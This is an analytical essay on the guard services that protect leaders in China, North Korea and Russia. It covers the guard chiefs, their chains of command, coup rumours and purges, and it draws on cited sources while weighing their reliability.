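Wang Dongxing rose quickly after organising the arrests of October 1976. In August 1977 the party made him a vice-chairman and one of the five members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, the highest body in China. Because he also kept control of the guards and the General Office, he could convene the committee and choose its armed guards as well as vote in it.

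But Wang was on the losing side of the main political argument. According to *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, he opposed the return of Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed in 1976. He had a secretary draft the "Two Whatevers", a promise to uphold whatever Mao had decided and follow whatever he had instructed. Deng came back in July 1977 anyway, and by the end of 1978 his allies were attacking Wang for persecuting officials during the Cultural Revolution. That December Wang lost control of the General Office and the guards, and in February 1980 he resigned from the Standing Committee.

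Wang's politics are enough to explain his fall. Wu De, who had helped Hua Guofeng plan the arrests but never commanded the guards, lost his Politburo seat at the same time. But Wang's opponents took away his guards fourteen months before they took his seat, so they probably saw the guards as the more urgent problem.

There is no sign that Wang tried to use the guards to save himself. In 1976 he had acted for Hua and Ye Jianying, and most of the generals had supported them. Two years later Hua was giving way to Deng, and the generals accepted it, so Wang would have had to act alone.

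The party then divided Wang Dongxing's jobs between Yao Yilin, an economic official who took over the General Office, and Yang Dezhong, who took over the guards. Deng's later choices to run the General Office had no close ties to him and joined the Politburo only after leaving the post.

### Whose men the guard chiefs were

Five men have run the Central Guard Bureau since Wang.

| Chief | In office | Earlier career | Leader who relied on him |
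|---|---|---|---|
| Yang Dezhong | December 1978 to August 1994 | Political commissar of the guard regiment | Deng Xiaoping |
| You Xigui | August 1994 to September 2007 | Guard regiment, from the 1950s | Jiang Zemin |
| Cao Qing | September 2007 to March 2015 | Bodyguard to Ye Jianying; took part in the 1976 arrests | Hu Jintao |
| Wang Shaojun | March 2015 to about 2021 | Deputy director of the bureau | Xi Jinping |
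| Zhou Hongxu | Since about 2021 | Army artillery and staff officer | Xi Jinping |

Hu Jintao became party leader in November 2002, but for nearly five years Jiang's man, You Xigui, remained in charge of his guards. The director of the General Office, Wang Gang, may also have been watching Hu on Jiang's behalf, according to the chapter on that office, which draws on interviews with its staff. Hu replaced both men in September 2007, a month before a party congress. The timing makes it more likely that he had waited until he was strong enough to replace them.

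The commentator Cheng Xiaonong gives two further reasons why new leaders wait. A quick dismissal would insult the previous leader, and it takes time to find someone trustworthy. Chinascope's *Central Security Bureau's Leadership Change* summarises his 2021 article, which appeared in the Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Communist Party. Some of the article's claims are doubtful. For example, Cheng writes that Deng moved the bureau from the General Office to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the armed forces, and that Jiang moved it back. But according to the chapter on the General Office, the bureau has been part of that office continuously since 1980, and the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao notes that Yang Dezhong was also a deputy director there.

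Deng may still have controlled the bureau in practice through the Central Military Commission, which he chaired. He left the post of general secretary to others and forced out two of them, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Neither seems to have had guards he could call on.

### Who gives the bureau its orders

The bureau formally has three superiors. It is part of the party's General Office, it still holds the title of Ninth Bureau of the Ministry of Public Security, and since January 2016 it has belonged to the CMC's Joint Staff Department.

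The bureau's police title is probably its least meaningful. The chapter on the General Office says the ministry shares leadership of the bureau, but Wikipedia says the ministry cannot command or manage it. A 2014 article on the state-run website China Net, one of the few official accounts of the bureau, also describes it as independent of the ministry and answerable to Xi's office. CNN cited that article in a September 2026 report, which the Kyrgyz site K-News published in Russian.

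The army has a larger role. It trains the bodyguards, gives officers their ranks and supplies the troops. Mao's old guard regiment survives as the Central Guard Unit, also known as Unit 61889, which on paper belongs to a division of the Beijing garrison. But the bureau controls the unit by appointing the bureau's own deputy directors to its leading posts, and the top leaders personally approve its commander. The garrison commander therefore appears unable to deploy the unit.

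It is less clear who gives the bureau its orders within the party. *New Leaders in “National” Security after China’s 20th Party Congress* (Greitens 2023) reports that Cai Qi, the director of the General Office since March 2023, is believed to oversee the bureau. The chapter on the General Office instead suggests that Xi has controlled the bureau directly since 2021. It bases this on the lack of credible information about who succeeded Wang Shaojun and on the judgment that Xi was less likely to trust the military. The first reason is much weaker now that Zhou Hongxu's appointment is public.

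The Ministry of Public Security has a separate protection arm, the Special Service Bureau, which mainly guards lower-ranking officials, foreign visitors and major events. Wang Xiaohong, who had worked with Xi in Fujian province, ran it before becoming minister in 2022. The bureau gives Xi a second pool of trained bodyguards under someone he has known for decades, but there is no good evidence that it guards him.

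### Bodyguards who report on their charges

The Central Guard Bureau's bodyguards also watch the leaders they protect. Cheng describes the same arrangement for the doctors and the staff who handle secret papers and telephones. They serve one official every day, but report to their own bureau and, through it, to the top leader.

Politburo members' bodyguards report to the chief of the Central Guard Bureau, which makes a plot among politicians very hard to arrange. Two members who met in secret would have to explain the meeting to their drivers and guards or leave them behind, which the guards would have reason to report. Members also cannot count on their bodyguards to resist an arrest, as Wang Hongwen discovered in 1976. The top leader has the same problem if the bureau chief turns against him, because his own guards report to the chief too.

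The bureau's duties include medicine and food. According to the chapter on the General Office, the bureau's director generally heads the committee that manages the leaders' health care, and under Mao a farm supervised by the guard regiment supplied their food. Cheng describes the health service as a separate bureau but says it too answers to the top leader rather than the patient. He says Mao knew that the premier, Zhou Enlai, had cancer and did not tell him. A Chinese guard chief who also supervised the leaders' doctors would find it easier to have a leader declared ill than the Soviet plotters of 1991 did.

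### Xi's changes and the arrests they prevent

Xi became party leader in November 2012 and kept Hu's guard chief, Cao Qing, for more than two years. In March 2015 the South China Morning Post's *Is Xi Jinping protecting himself from an internal threat?* cited three sources as saying that Wang Shaojun, the bureau's executive deputy commander, was taking over both the bureau and the guard regiment. Cao was moving to the Beijing Military Area Command as a deputy commander.

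Cao owed his promotion to a previous leader, so keeping him risked a repeat of 1976. A replacement who owed the job to Xi would be harder for Hu's or Jiang's old allies to approach. But Xi cannot have feared Cao much, since he gave him a senior army post near the capital.

The allegation that the bureau had used Xi's aircraft to smuggle ivory out of Africa came from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a London campaign group, which published it in November 2014 and relied on ivory traders in Tanzania. Cheng claims instead that Xi leaked it to the *New York Times* and the BBC to prepare for Cao's removal. Xi may have found the allegation useful, but it is poor evidence that he used the foreign press to prepare for the removal.

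Xi then reorganised the army around Beijing. In early 2016 he abolished the military regions, including the one to which he had just sent Cao, and the garrison passed to a new army headquarters. This made it harder to use the army against the guards, as the Soviet plotters did in 1953, because the general who commanded the region no longer commanded the garrison as well. Wang Chunning also replaced Pan Liangshi as garrison commander that year, but a new commander gives less protection because the garrison's regiments may ignore him, as Seoul's did in 1979.

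The People's Armed Police, a large paramilitary force for riots, disasters and guarding important sites, answered to both the government and the CMC until the end of 2017, and local police chiefs had a say in its use. SinoInsider's *The Deeper Implications of China's Armed Police Reform* (2018) explains that under Zhou Yongkang, the party's security chief from 2007 to 2012, the party's security secretary in each province was usually also the police chief. The police chief was by custom first political commissar of the province's armed police, so Zhou could move troops by giving orders to those secretaries, without going through the army.

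On 1 January 2018 Xi put the armed police under the Central Military Commission alone, so a security chief who wanted them to surround a leader's residence would now need the military's cooperation. SinoInsider, a consultancy, repeats a report that Wang Jianping, a former armed police commander, had joined a coup plot by Zhou Yongkang. It offers no evidence, and the court that jailed Zhou in 2015 convicted him of bribery, abuse of power and leaking state secrets.

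The 2018 reform had a drawback for Xi, because the armed police had helped to counterbalance the army when they were partly under civilian control. The garrison, the armed police and the army now all take orders from one commission. Xi chairs it, but its senior generals run the forces day to day, so a disloyal vice-chairman would have more troops under him than before.

Xi also brought in men from outside the guard. According to Cheng, Chen Denglü became deputy director and political commissar of the bureau in 2018, after serving as political commissar of the 91st Division in Fujian, where Xi worked from 1985 to 2002. Wang Ning, who succeeded Wang Jianping as head of the armed police, had commanded the same division. Officers who know few people in the forces they join have fewer potential co-conspirators there, at least at first.

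Xi wanted an ally running the General Office from the start. Ling Jihua, its director from 2007 to 2012, allegedly tapped other leaders' secure telephones, and investigators reportedly found 2,700 of the office's secret documents at his home, though these allegations come from the party that purged him. Xi's first two directors, Li Zhanshu and then Ding Xuexiang, had Politburo seats. Cai Qi was already on the Standing Committee when he took over in 2023, so he can both organise its meetings and vote in them, as Wang Dongxing could from 1977. If Cai also controls the guards, Xi has recreated the post that Deng's allies broke up in 1978. Xi may accept this because Cai owes his career to him, as Wang owed his to Mao, and Wang did nothing against Mao while Mao was alive.

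### Zhou Hongxu comes into view

The party did not announce Wang Shaojun's successor. Cheng dates Wang's departure to 2019, while the chapter on the General Office dates it to 2021. State media confirmed that he had been the bureau's chief only after his death in April 2023, which they took three months to report. The handover probably took place around 2021, when Wang was in his mid-sixties and Zhou was first linked to the post.

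Zhou is a 55-year-old major general from Chongqing. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he commanded an artillery regiment, ran training for the Chengdu Military Region and served as deputy chief of staff of the army in the Northern Theatre Command. CNN, however, reports that almost nothing is known about his education and background.

Cheng calls Zhou the first chief to come from outside the bureau, which is probably only partly right. CNN identified Zhou sitting behind Xi at a summit in Kathmandu in October 2019, where a staff officer from the army in north-east China would have had no obvious reason to be. If the identification is correct, Zhou had probably joined Xi's guards well before he took charge of them, and Xi had time to observe him.

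Lianhe Zaobao noticed in state television footage that Zhou sat among the Chinese officials when Xi met the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi on 12 September 2026. Guard chiefs usually stand at the back on such occasions. Twelve days later the White House published its guest list for a state dinner in Xi's honour. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the list gave Zhou two titles, chief of the Central Guard Bureau and deputy director of the General Office. The Associated Press version, in ABC News' *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026), has only the second, but the agency seems to have shortened several other titles. Cai Qi and Xi's secretary, Lyu Luhua, were also at the dinner.

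Yang Dezhong and You Xigui had held the same two posts, so Zhou's second title restores an old arrangement. The title formally places him under Cai in the General Office. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether he takes orders about Xi's safety from Cai or only from Xi. The size of the bureau, its shift arrangements and the names of Xi's closest bodyguards are also unknown.

### Coup rumours

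Rumours of a coup in Beijing have circulated several times since 2012. In March 2012, after the party dismissed the politician Bo Xilai, people online claimed that there had been gunfire and that Zhou Yongkang had tried to seize power. In September 2022, Xi stayed out of sight after a summit in Uzbekistan, and a rumour spread that he was under house arrest. In one version, the retired leaders Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had taken control of the Central Guard Bureau. Nobody produced an order, a named witness or a picture from the leaders' compound, and Xi reappeared at an exhibition in Beijing on 27 September.

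In most of the 2025 stories, Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the CMC, was quietly running the country while Xi remained as a figurehead. *Terminal Authority* (Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence that summer and found no visible sign that Xi's authority had meaningfully weakened. The authorities announced an investigation of Zhang in January 2026. In October a party plenum confirmed his expulsion and that of Liu Zhenli, who had headed the Joint Staff Department, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *刘建超、钟绍军等33人被开除党籍 李云泽被撤销党内职务* (2026). Zhang would probably have prevented this if he had been running the country.

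Newer rumours concern the guards themselves. In September 2026 the commentator Du Zheng, writing for Aboluowang, a Chinese-language site critical of the party, repeated a story that Zhou Hongxu had Wang Shaojun poisoned for disloyalty. In another version, Zhou informed on Wang, who killed himself. Du admits that neither can be confirmed. Officially, Wang died of an unspecified illness, and no medical record, named source or known investigation contradicts that account.

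Du also suggests that Zhou helped detain Zhang Youxia. This is plausible because the bureau is well placed to detain a senior leader, but there is no public evidence of who carried out the arrest.

### Secure control or distrust?

Xi's changes can be read as a sign that he was securely in control. Hu needed nearly five years to install his own guard chief, whereas Xi took less than two and a half. Every leader since Deng has wanted his own chief, so Cao's removal can be explained without a plot. Wang Shaojun may have retired because of age or poor health. Two changes of chief in fourteen years is not especially frequent, although it is more than under Deng or Jiang.

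Cheng thinks the changes show that Xi distrusts the bureau. When outsiders are brought in, the bureau's own officers see that they have little chance of promotion and may lose their jobs, which is unlikely to make them loyal. In his view, Xi would risk their disloyalty only if he feared that the guards had been drawn into struggles within the party. The secrecy about Zhou fits this reading, but the party has become more secretive about many officials close to Xi.

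Events outside the bureau give better grounds for suspicion. Xi put Wang Chunning in charge of the Beijing garrison in 2016 and the armed police in 2020, two of the jobs that mattered most to Xi's safety. He apparently stopped trusting Wang, who was among nine generals whose expulsion the defence ministry announced in October 2025. Six months earlier, Lam (2025) had argued in *Personnel Problems Are Becoming Personal Problems for Xi Jinping* that purges of Xi's military allies could mean that his enemies in the army were removing them. Lam still expected Xi to stay in power, because nobody looked able to replace him.

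Xi is unlikely to distrust Zhou personally, since he would have had little reason in 2026 to give a guard chief he feared a second post and a seat at a summit. Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, told CNN that Xi may have wanted people to notice Zhou and might have a larger role in mind for him. The next party congress, due in autumn 2027, could provide one. Zhou has no known Politburo seat or political following, which makes him much less dangerous than Wang Dongxing was in 1977, but a promotion would begin to change that.

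## North Korea's Guard Command and the Kim family

Kim Jong Un kept his father's guard chief even longer than Hu Jintao kept Jiang Zemin's. General Yun Jong-rin led the Guard Command when Kim took over North Korea in December 2011, and he stayed until 2018 or 2020 (sources disagree on the date). According to PBS's *Inside Kim Jong-un's Military Shake-Up*, Yun had once been a bodyguard of Kim's father, Kim Jong Il. Kim had less reason than Hu to replace the guard chief quickly, because his predecessor was his father and had died.

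### From the bodyguards to the city limits

For years Kim's closest guards belonged to a ruling-party office called Office No. 6, or the Main Office of Adjutants. In June 2018, North Korea Leadership Watch's *OGD (The Road Song) and The Ghost of Sejanus* estimated that the office had about 200 guards, most of whom had just gone to Singapore for Kim's meeting with President Donald Trump. According to The War Zone's *Kim Jong Un’s Praetorian Guards Are Really A 100,000 Man Personal Army*, each had served at least ten years in the Guard Command, and they also planned Kim's public events.

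The Guard Command itself looks after the places where Kim works, sleeps and travels. It has tanks, anti-aircraft guns and its own construction troops.

Around 2019 Kim split up the bodyguard. According to North Korea Leadership Watch's *Capital Defense Command*, he moved Office No. 6 from the party's Organisation and Guidance Department, which controls senior appointments, to his direct control. He also turned parts of the Guard Command into two separate departments. State media have shown four guard bodies since 2020, and the party's Guard Office appears to be the old Office No. 6. The sizes below are 2018 estimates, and the chiefs are those who appeared at a parade in October 2025.

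| Force | Main task or position | Estimated size | Chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Guard Office | Beside Kim | About 200 | Song Jun Sol |
| Guard Department | Close escort and security | Unknown | Kim Yong Ho |
| State Affairs Commission Guard Department | Outer lines around Kim; senior officials and some relatives | Unknown | Ro Yong Chol |
| Guard Command | Residences, offices, roads and supplies | About 100,000 | Ra Chol Jin |
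| Pyongyang Defence Command (91st Corps) | 3 to 10 miles from the city centre | About 70,000 | Choe Kwang Il |
| III Corps | 20 to 35 miles from the city centre | About 45,000 | Ri Kyong Chol |

The Pyongyang Defence Command and III Corps make up most of the capital garrison, and Kim keeps them at a distance. In 2018 the Defence Command's nearest troops were three miles from his headquarters. On several occasions Guard Command armour left hidden or underground positions and drove close to Defence Command units, which North Korea Leadership Watch interpreted as rehearsals for a battle between the two. South and west of the city, Defence Command and III Corps units shared the same districts but apparently had no direct line to each other and had to communicate through the Supreme Command. This makes it harder for their officers to plot together, but it would also slow them down in a war.

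The size estimates in the table are less certain than they look. Published figures for the Guard Command mostly fall between 95,000 and 120,000, but many writers rely on the same analyst, Michael Madden, who runs North Korea Leadership Watch, so their agreement is weak evidence. The counts also cover different groups of people. The figure of 100,000 includes builders, drivers and supply troops, and far fewer would fight to defend a palace. The table gives 200 for the adjutants' office, but Hot Air's *How (not) to kill Kim Jong Un* (2017) describes it as the size of a brigade, normally a few thousand soldiers, though only five or six of them stay within reach of Kim.

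Estimates also change over time. The 2018 figures for the Defence Command and III Corps add up to 115,000 troops, but in March 2026 North Korea Leadership Watch gave 70,000 to 100,000 for the two together. It did not explain whether some had left or the earlier figure had been too high.

### What keeps the guards loyal

The Kims recruit strangers as guards, whereas Saddam Hussein filled his most sensitive units with relatives and tribesmen. Lee Young-kuk, a former bodyguard of Kim Jong Il who defected, described recruiters lining up pupils in secondary schools and checking their height, faces and *songbun*, the state's hereditary grading of families by political reliability. Recruiters preferred the children of workers, farmers and soldiers, and took only one from each family. Recruits then had no contact with home for twelve or thirteen years.

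A farmer's son from the provinces has no relatives in the Politburo who might ask him for favours, and he owes his position entirely to the Kim family. But Mao also favoured poor peasants, and his guard regiment still arrested his widow. Lee's account is also old, and the recruitment rules may have changed since.

The posts bring privileges. *Former Kim Il Sung bodyguard recounts his dramatic journey* (Jooheon Kim, 2026) tells the story of Park Sang-il, who remembers his post in the founding leader's bodyguard as coveted. The state later assigned him to run a factory in the border region, but he eventually left the country anyway.

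The Guard Command also spies on the elite. In 2018 it was collating reports from the security services, the army's political bureau and the party, and it sometimes listened to phone calls in the capital. According to The War Zone, one of the Guard Command's departments helps run the landlines that senior officials use. The Guard Command also supplies their drivers and bodyguards, so a minister who discussed a plot by phone or in his car would risk being overheard.

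Other bodies watch army and guard officers. Bob Collins, a longtime adviser to American forces in South Korea, told The Washington Times (2024) that "every officer down to company level has a political officer on his shoulder." Commanders, political officers and security agents report separately to the Organisation and Guidance Department. The Military Security Command, the army's counter-intelligence service, also monitors officers.

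A unit also needs permission to move. Kim Kwang-jin, a former finance official who defected in 2003, told the newspaper that an army chief of staff lost his post early in Kim Jong Un's rule for failing to report troop movements. The newspaper names him as Ri Yong-gil, but this may be a mistake for Ri Yong-ho, whom Kim Jong Un purged in July 2012 for reasons that PBS calls unclear.

In 2018 the bodyguards, the Guard Command, the Defence Command and III Corps all reported directly to Kim, though the last two formally belonged to the army's General Staff. He could hear from each without relying on another, which Gorbachev could not do in 1991.

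Khrushchev's and Gorbachev's opponents moved against them while they were on holiday. When Kim Jong Un goes abroad, the Guard Command keeps as many troops around and beneath the party headquarters in Pyongyang as when he is in his office. During Kim's trip to Singapore, Ri Pyong Chol, an older relative of his wife, probably sat in for him at the Supreme Command or in Kim's office.

### The plots of the 1990s

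In August 1993 a defector in Seoul, Lim Song Son, said that North Korean officers had tried in 1992 to overthrow Kim Il Sung, the state's founder and Kim Jong Un's grandfather. According to Lim, the regime then executed ten senior officers. McCarthy (1993), in *North Korea 'coup' fuels security fears*, warned that nobody could confirm his account. South Korean intelligence had already debriefed Lim, and his story matched the image of the North that Seoul wanted to promote.

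Later versions are much more detailed. In the best-known one, officers planned to put a live shell in a tank for the parade of 25 April 1992 and fire it at the reviewing stand. They had trained at the Frunze Military Academy in Moscow and been impressed by Gorbachev's reforms. An official who knew nothing of the plot replaced the capital defence unit's tanks with the ministry's, which prevented the attack. McCarthy's report mentions neither the parade nor the tank. If the story is true, it does not show that Kim's protection worked, because the weapon was to come from the forces defending the capital and the plot failed by accident.

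The evidence for the purge is stronger than the evidence for the plot. Kim Kwang-jin was in Pyongyang in 1996, when rumours of a coup spread, and remembers two or three months of terror. His English professor disappeared because her husband, a doctor, had studied in Russia, and the authorities later executed the husband. Civilian exchange students also vanished. The security services were apparently hunting everyone with a Russian connection, perhaps because they had no list of plotters. According to The Washington Times, neither Kim Kwang-jin nor outside analysts have established that anyone even contemplated a coup. He thinks some Frunze graduates had simply talked too freely about the changes they had seen.

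The Sixth Corps affair involved a whole army corps, based in Chongjin in the far north-east. Daily NK's *Remembering the Coup d'etat in 1996* describes it as a genuine plot, discovered before it could start. The corps's political officers led it and recruited battalion commanders and provincial officials. If so, the people assigned to watch the officers had organised the conspiracy. But the corps was on the border with China during a famine, and its officers may have been fighting Pyongyang over the profits of smuggling and trade.

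Accounts differ even on the date of the arrests, which Daily NK puts in 1996 and others in April 1995. The earlier date fits better with the career of Kim Yong Chun, the general whom Pyongyang sent to take over the corps, because he became chief of the General Staff in October 1995. In *KPA Marshal Kim Yong Chun dead at 82*, Tertitskiy (2018) thinks it quite likely that Kim ensured the state's survival, but cautions that questions remain about his part in suppressing the corps.

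It is well established that the regime disbanded the Sixth Corps and executed some of its officers, but not that those officers had planned a coup. There is also no good evidence that guard troops were involved in either affair. The Washington Times describes "Pyongyang loyalists" storming the corps headquarters but does not identify their unit. According to another story, Kim Jong Il responded to coup attempts by dismissing dozens of guard officers and adding 200 men to his personal bodyguard. If true, this suggests he had doubts about the guards, but the story is as hard to check as the plots.

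### Do the guards explain why there has been no coup?

No one has overthrown a Kim since the state was founded in 1948. This is weak evidence of how well the family's guards protect it, because as far as outsiders can tell, they have never had to fight off an attempt.

Informers may expose plots before they reach the palace. Suppose a plot needs ten recruits, and each person approached has a one-in-five chance of informing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody informs is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. The guards would then face only one plot in nine, and even fairly poor guards could have an excellent record. Alternatively, officers may never start plotting because they expect the Guard Command to beat them, which would look the same from outside.

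Counterbalancing alone cannot be what has protected the Kims, because it failed to protect Park Chung-hee in South Korea in 1979. On paper, his rival security services closely resembled the Kims', yet the chief of one killed him and the chief of another, Chun Doo-hwan, took over the country within two months. Unlike the North, South Korea had no ruling party with a political officer beside every company commander, and Chun's friends in Hanahoe, a secret group of army officers, could meet, telephone one another and move brigades overnight.

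North Korean officers may also fear what would follow a coup. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a strong enemy helps keep commanders loyal, and a North Korean general who split the army would have to worry about South Korea and the United States. Chun faced an enemy just across the border and still pulled a regiment away from it, but he had an American ally to deter an invasion. A North Korean general could not be sure that China would do the same for him, and he and his family might lose everything if the South absorbed the country.

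The surveillance has gaps. Pak Hui Chol ran the department for party life and personnel in the army's General Political Bureau from 2022 to 2026. According to Madden's *Changes in the KPA High Command* (2026), he used the post to build a network of associates who sold jobs in the bureau and the defence ministry. Madden does not think Pak was challenging Kim directly, but Pak had created a "shadow hierarchy" inside an organisation meant to keep the army loyal, and officers who had bought their posts from him had a reason to protect him. A network that can sell promotions in secret could conceivably also hide a plot against Kim.

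The guards probably make it much harder to kill or capture Kim quickly. A plotter who cannot do that needs more troops and accomplices, any of whom may report the plot. The guards and the party's surveillance therefore reinforce each other. North Korea has used both for so long that it is impossible to measure their separate effects from its history.

### New guard chiefs and a new corps

In October 2024 South Korea's National Intelligence Service told legislators that Kim Jong Un had tightened his security because of possible attempts on his life. His guards were using vehicles that jam communications and equipment that detects drones, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea boosting Kim's security amid assassination fears* (2024). His public activities that year had also reached 110, about 60 percent more than the year before, according to NDTV's *North Korea Ups Kim Jong-Un Security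 Due To 'Assassination Possibility'* (2024). The added security may be partly due to these more frequent appearances.

North Korea Leadership Watch's *Bodyguard Personnel Changes* identifies three new guard chiefs at the October 2025 parade, who lead the party Guard Office, the State Affairs Commission's Guard Department and the Guard Command. Among the guard chiefs, only Kim Yong Ho, of a separate Guard Department, kept his job. The commanders of the Pyongyang Defence Command and III Corps also stayed, so the changes were confined to the people nearest Kim Jong Un.

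South Korea's Unification Ministry confirmed the three changes on 13 January 2026 but did not give exact dates or a reason, according to the Yonhap report carried by eNewsTime. News agencies suggested that Kim feared assassination. In The Standard's *North Korea's Kim revamps private security detail, South says*, the analyst Hong Min says Kim's security changed in October 2024, when Kim sent troops to help Russia fight Ukraine. An expert quoted in the article links the deployment to the new chief of the Guard Command, which handles defence against drones and electronic attack.

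The timing fits the Guard Command, whose previous chief, Kwak Chang Sik, was still active there in early 2025, but not the State Affairs Commission's Guard Department, whose chief stopped appearing with Kim in the summer of 2024, before the troops left. Kwak had held his post for about seven years, so his replacement could have been routine.

North Korea Leadership Watch believes Kim may have lost some of his enthusiasm for the Guard Command, judging partly by his reactions when its troops march past him at parades. Little of the available evidence is more direct. In February 2026 state television identified Choe Kwang Il, until then known as head of the Pyongyang Defence Command, as commander of a new Capital Defence Corps. The corps may be another ring of 30,000 to 60,000 troops, but North Korea Leadership Watch thinks it is more likely to be a headquarters that coordinates the forces around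 Pyongyang and reports to Kim.

A coordinating headquarters would let Kim bypass the General Staff and would help the capital's forces fight together. It would also give one general a view of units that previously could not communicate with each other. Kim had probably been considering the new corps for at least five years, although some observers might connect it with drone attacks around Moscow or the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January.

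The services that watch the elite are changing as well. By June 2026 the Ministry of State Security had become the National Intelligence Agency, and 38 North's *Internal Security and IC Changes* (2026) expects it to do less secret-police work at home while a new police force takes on some political security. On 29 August Kim appointed Om Ju Ho to head the Military Security Command, its second new director since May 2025, and moved his predecessor, Yu Kwang U, to the General Political Bureau, where Pak had built his network. Madden notes that officers have often rotated between the two organisations. Rotation gives a director less time to build a following, but it also means the man responsible for detecting an army plot may be new to the job.

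## Russia's Federal Protective Service, 1991 to 2022

Mikhail Gorbachev took his guards away from the KGB within ten days of returning from Foros. On 31 August 1991 he turned its Ninth Directorate into a security directorate inside the Soviet president's office. One deputy was in charge of protecting Gorbachev, and another, Alexander Korzhakov, was in charge of protecting Boris Yeltsin. Korzhakov had joined the Ninth Directorate in 1968 as a private in the Kremlin regiment.

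Korzhakov thought the old system had made Gorbachev's capture easy. In Military Review's *To replace the "nine"*, he says that a Soviet leader's chief bodyguard had at least two dozen superiors, any of whom could order him to abandon the leader. In memoir extracts published in Military Review, Gorbachev's chief bodyguard, Vladimir Medvedev, describes such an order. When General Plekhanov told him to fly to Moscow, Medvedev demanded the order in writing. Plekhanov wrote it, then gave him three minutes to pack. Medvedev's story fits what others saw of his departure, though he had his reputation to defend.

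Korzhakov's new Presidential Security Service, known by its Russian initials as the SBP, answered only to the president, who alone could appoint or dismiss its head. It began in July 1991 with twelve people and chose its own recruits. Korzhakov's deputy, Boris Ratnikov, brought in about a dozen officers who had served in Afghanistan. He says they came "not so much to serve Yeltsin as to work for Korzhakov". The reform removed the KGB from the chain of command but left the president dependent on Korzhakov's friends.

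When the Soviet Union broke up that December, Yeltsin took over the rest of the old Ninth almost unchanged and renamed it the Main Protection Directorate, or GUO. Korzhakov became its first deputy head while continuing to run the SBP.

### The bodyguard in politics

Yeltsin had good reason to trust Korzhakov. The KGB had assigned Korzhakov to guard him in 1985. After Yeltsin fell out with the party leadership, the KGB withdrew its guards and warned them to keep away from him. Korzhakov still went to Yeltsin's birthday party in February 1989, and the KGB dismissed him that month. He went on guarding Yeltsin without pay.

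In September 1993 Yeltsin disbanded the Russian parliament by decree, in violation of the constitution. Deputies barricaded themselves in the White House, and their armed supporters attacked the television centre. Yeltsin later credited Korzhakov with the plan to storm the White House, according to a dossier by Canada's refugee board, *General Aleksandr Korzhakov including the branches of the Russian security service*.

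Ratnikov and Korzhakov say they had first suggested changing the parliament building's guards at night, sealing the offices and turning the deputies away in the morning. Korzhakov says they tried this twice and that leaks stopped them both times. Both men would probably prefer to be remembered for this bloodless plan. Although the guard could plan an assault on parliament, it needed the army to carry it out. Army tanks shelled the building on 4 October, and Yeltsin recalled that he first had to promise his defence minister a written order.

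After the crisis, Yeltsin feared plots and relied on Korzhakov more than ever, according to The Moscow Times' *Korzhakov Drinks to an Era*. Two SBP departments investigated corruption in the Kremlin and the government, largely to collect compromising material on rivals, according to Mark Galeotti's *Role of Russian FSO expands beyond presidential protection*. Korzhakov also wrote to the prime minister about oil export quotas. In late 1994 a panel of experts ranked him the fourth most powerful politician in Russia (The Moscow Times' *Korzhakov*).

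On 2 December 1994, about thirty masked SBP men, with help from the GUO, raided the Moscow headquarters of Most, a bank that belonged to the media owner Vladimir Gusinsky. Korzhakov says Gusinsky's guards had fired on an SBP car. The head of counterintelligence in Moscow, an ally of Gusinsky, tried to stop the search, but Korzhakov's men ignored him. Yeltsin soon dismissed the counterintelligence head.

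In July 1995 Korzhakov also gained control of the GUO, whose chief, Mikhail Barsukov, left to run the Federal Security Service (FSB), the KGB's main successor inside Russia. Barsukov's son was married to Korzhakov's daughter, so four years after Foros, in-laws ran the president's guards and the service best placed to catch them plotting. This was not much safer than when Kryuchkov controlled both, except that Korzhakov seemed devoted to Yeltsin.

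Estimates of how many men Korzhakov had vary widely. The dossier gives both 1,500 and more than 4,000, and *Only Russia could have produced a man like Korzhakov*, in the London Review of Books, mentions estimates of 30,000. The lowest figure is the most likely for the SBP alone, since the whole GUO had only about 10,000 staff.

### Dismissed in a day

In May 1996 Korzhakov publicly called for postponing that summer's presidential election. Yeltsin held it and led the first round on 16 June with about 35 percent of the vote. On the evening of 19 June, SBP officers arrested two of his campaign aides as they left the White House, by then the seat of government, with $500,000 in a box. The officers questioned them for eleven hours. One aide later said the officers had pressed him for damaging information about Korzhakov's enemies (Time's *The Plot Thickens*).

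Anatoly Chubais, who ran the campaign, alerted the television networks, which reported through the night that Korzhakov was attempting a coup. On 20 June Yeltsin dismissed Korzhakov, Barsukov and their ally Oleg Soskovets, a deputy prime minister. There is no good evidence that any of them meant to seize the president. Yeltsin said the arrests had nothing to do with his decision and complained that the men "began to take too much on them and to give too little".

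Korzhakov, the dismissed guard chief, had commanded the armed men who protected Yeltsin. Pavel Voshchanov, once Yeltsin's press secretary, had also said that Korzhakov knew enough to ruin the president. Yet Korzhakov left without resisting and promised to remain loyal.

Korzhakov may not have wanted to hurt Yeltsin, but he was also unlikely to succeed if he resisted. Yeltsin had just come first in the first round of the presidential election, while Korzhakov's authority came entirely from Yeltsin. The television reports had alerted everyone to a possible coup before anyone could claim that one had succeeded. Yeltsin had also just appointed Alexander Lebed, a retired general popular with soldiers, head of the Security Council. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kremlin Purge Shifts Power Away From Hard-Liners to Gen. Lebed* suggests that this appointment gave Yeltsin the confidence to sack all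 three men at once.

Yeltsin replaced Korzhakov with Anatoly Kuznetsov, a bodyguard with no political ambitions. The Jamestown Foundation's *Korzhakov's Replacement Named* (1996) described the SBP, which had almost 1,500 men, as "in the doldrums" by August. Korzhakov won a seat in parliament the following February and published a hostile memoir, which embarrassed Yeltsin but did not bring him down. Yeltsin's cook and about a dozen security officers lost their jobs for celebrating the election victory, just as Korzhakov had lost his for attending a birthday party.

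### What the law allows

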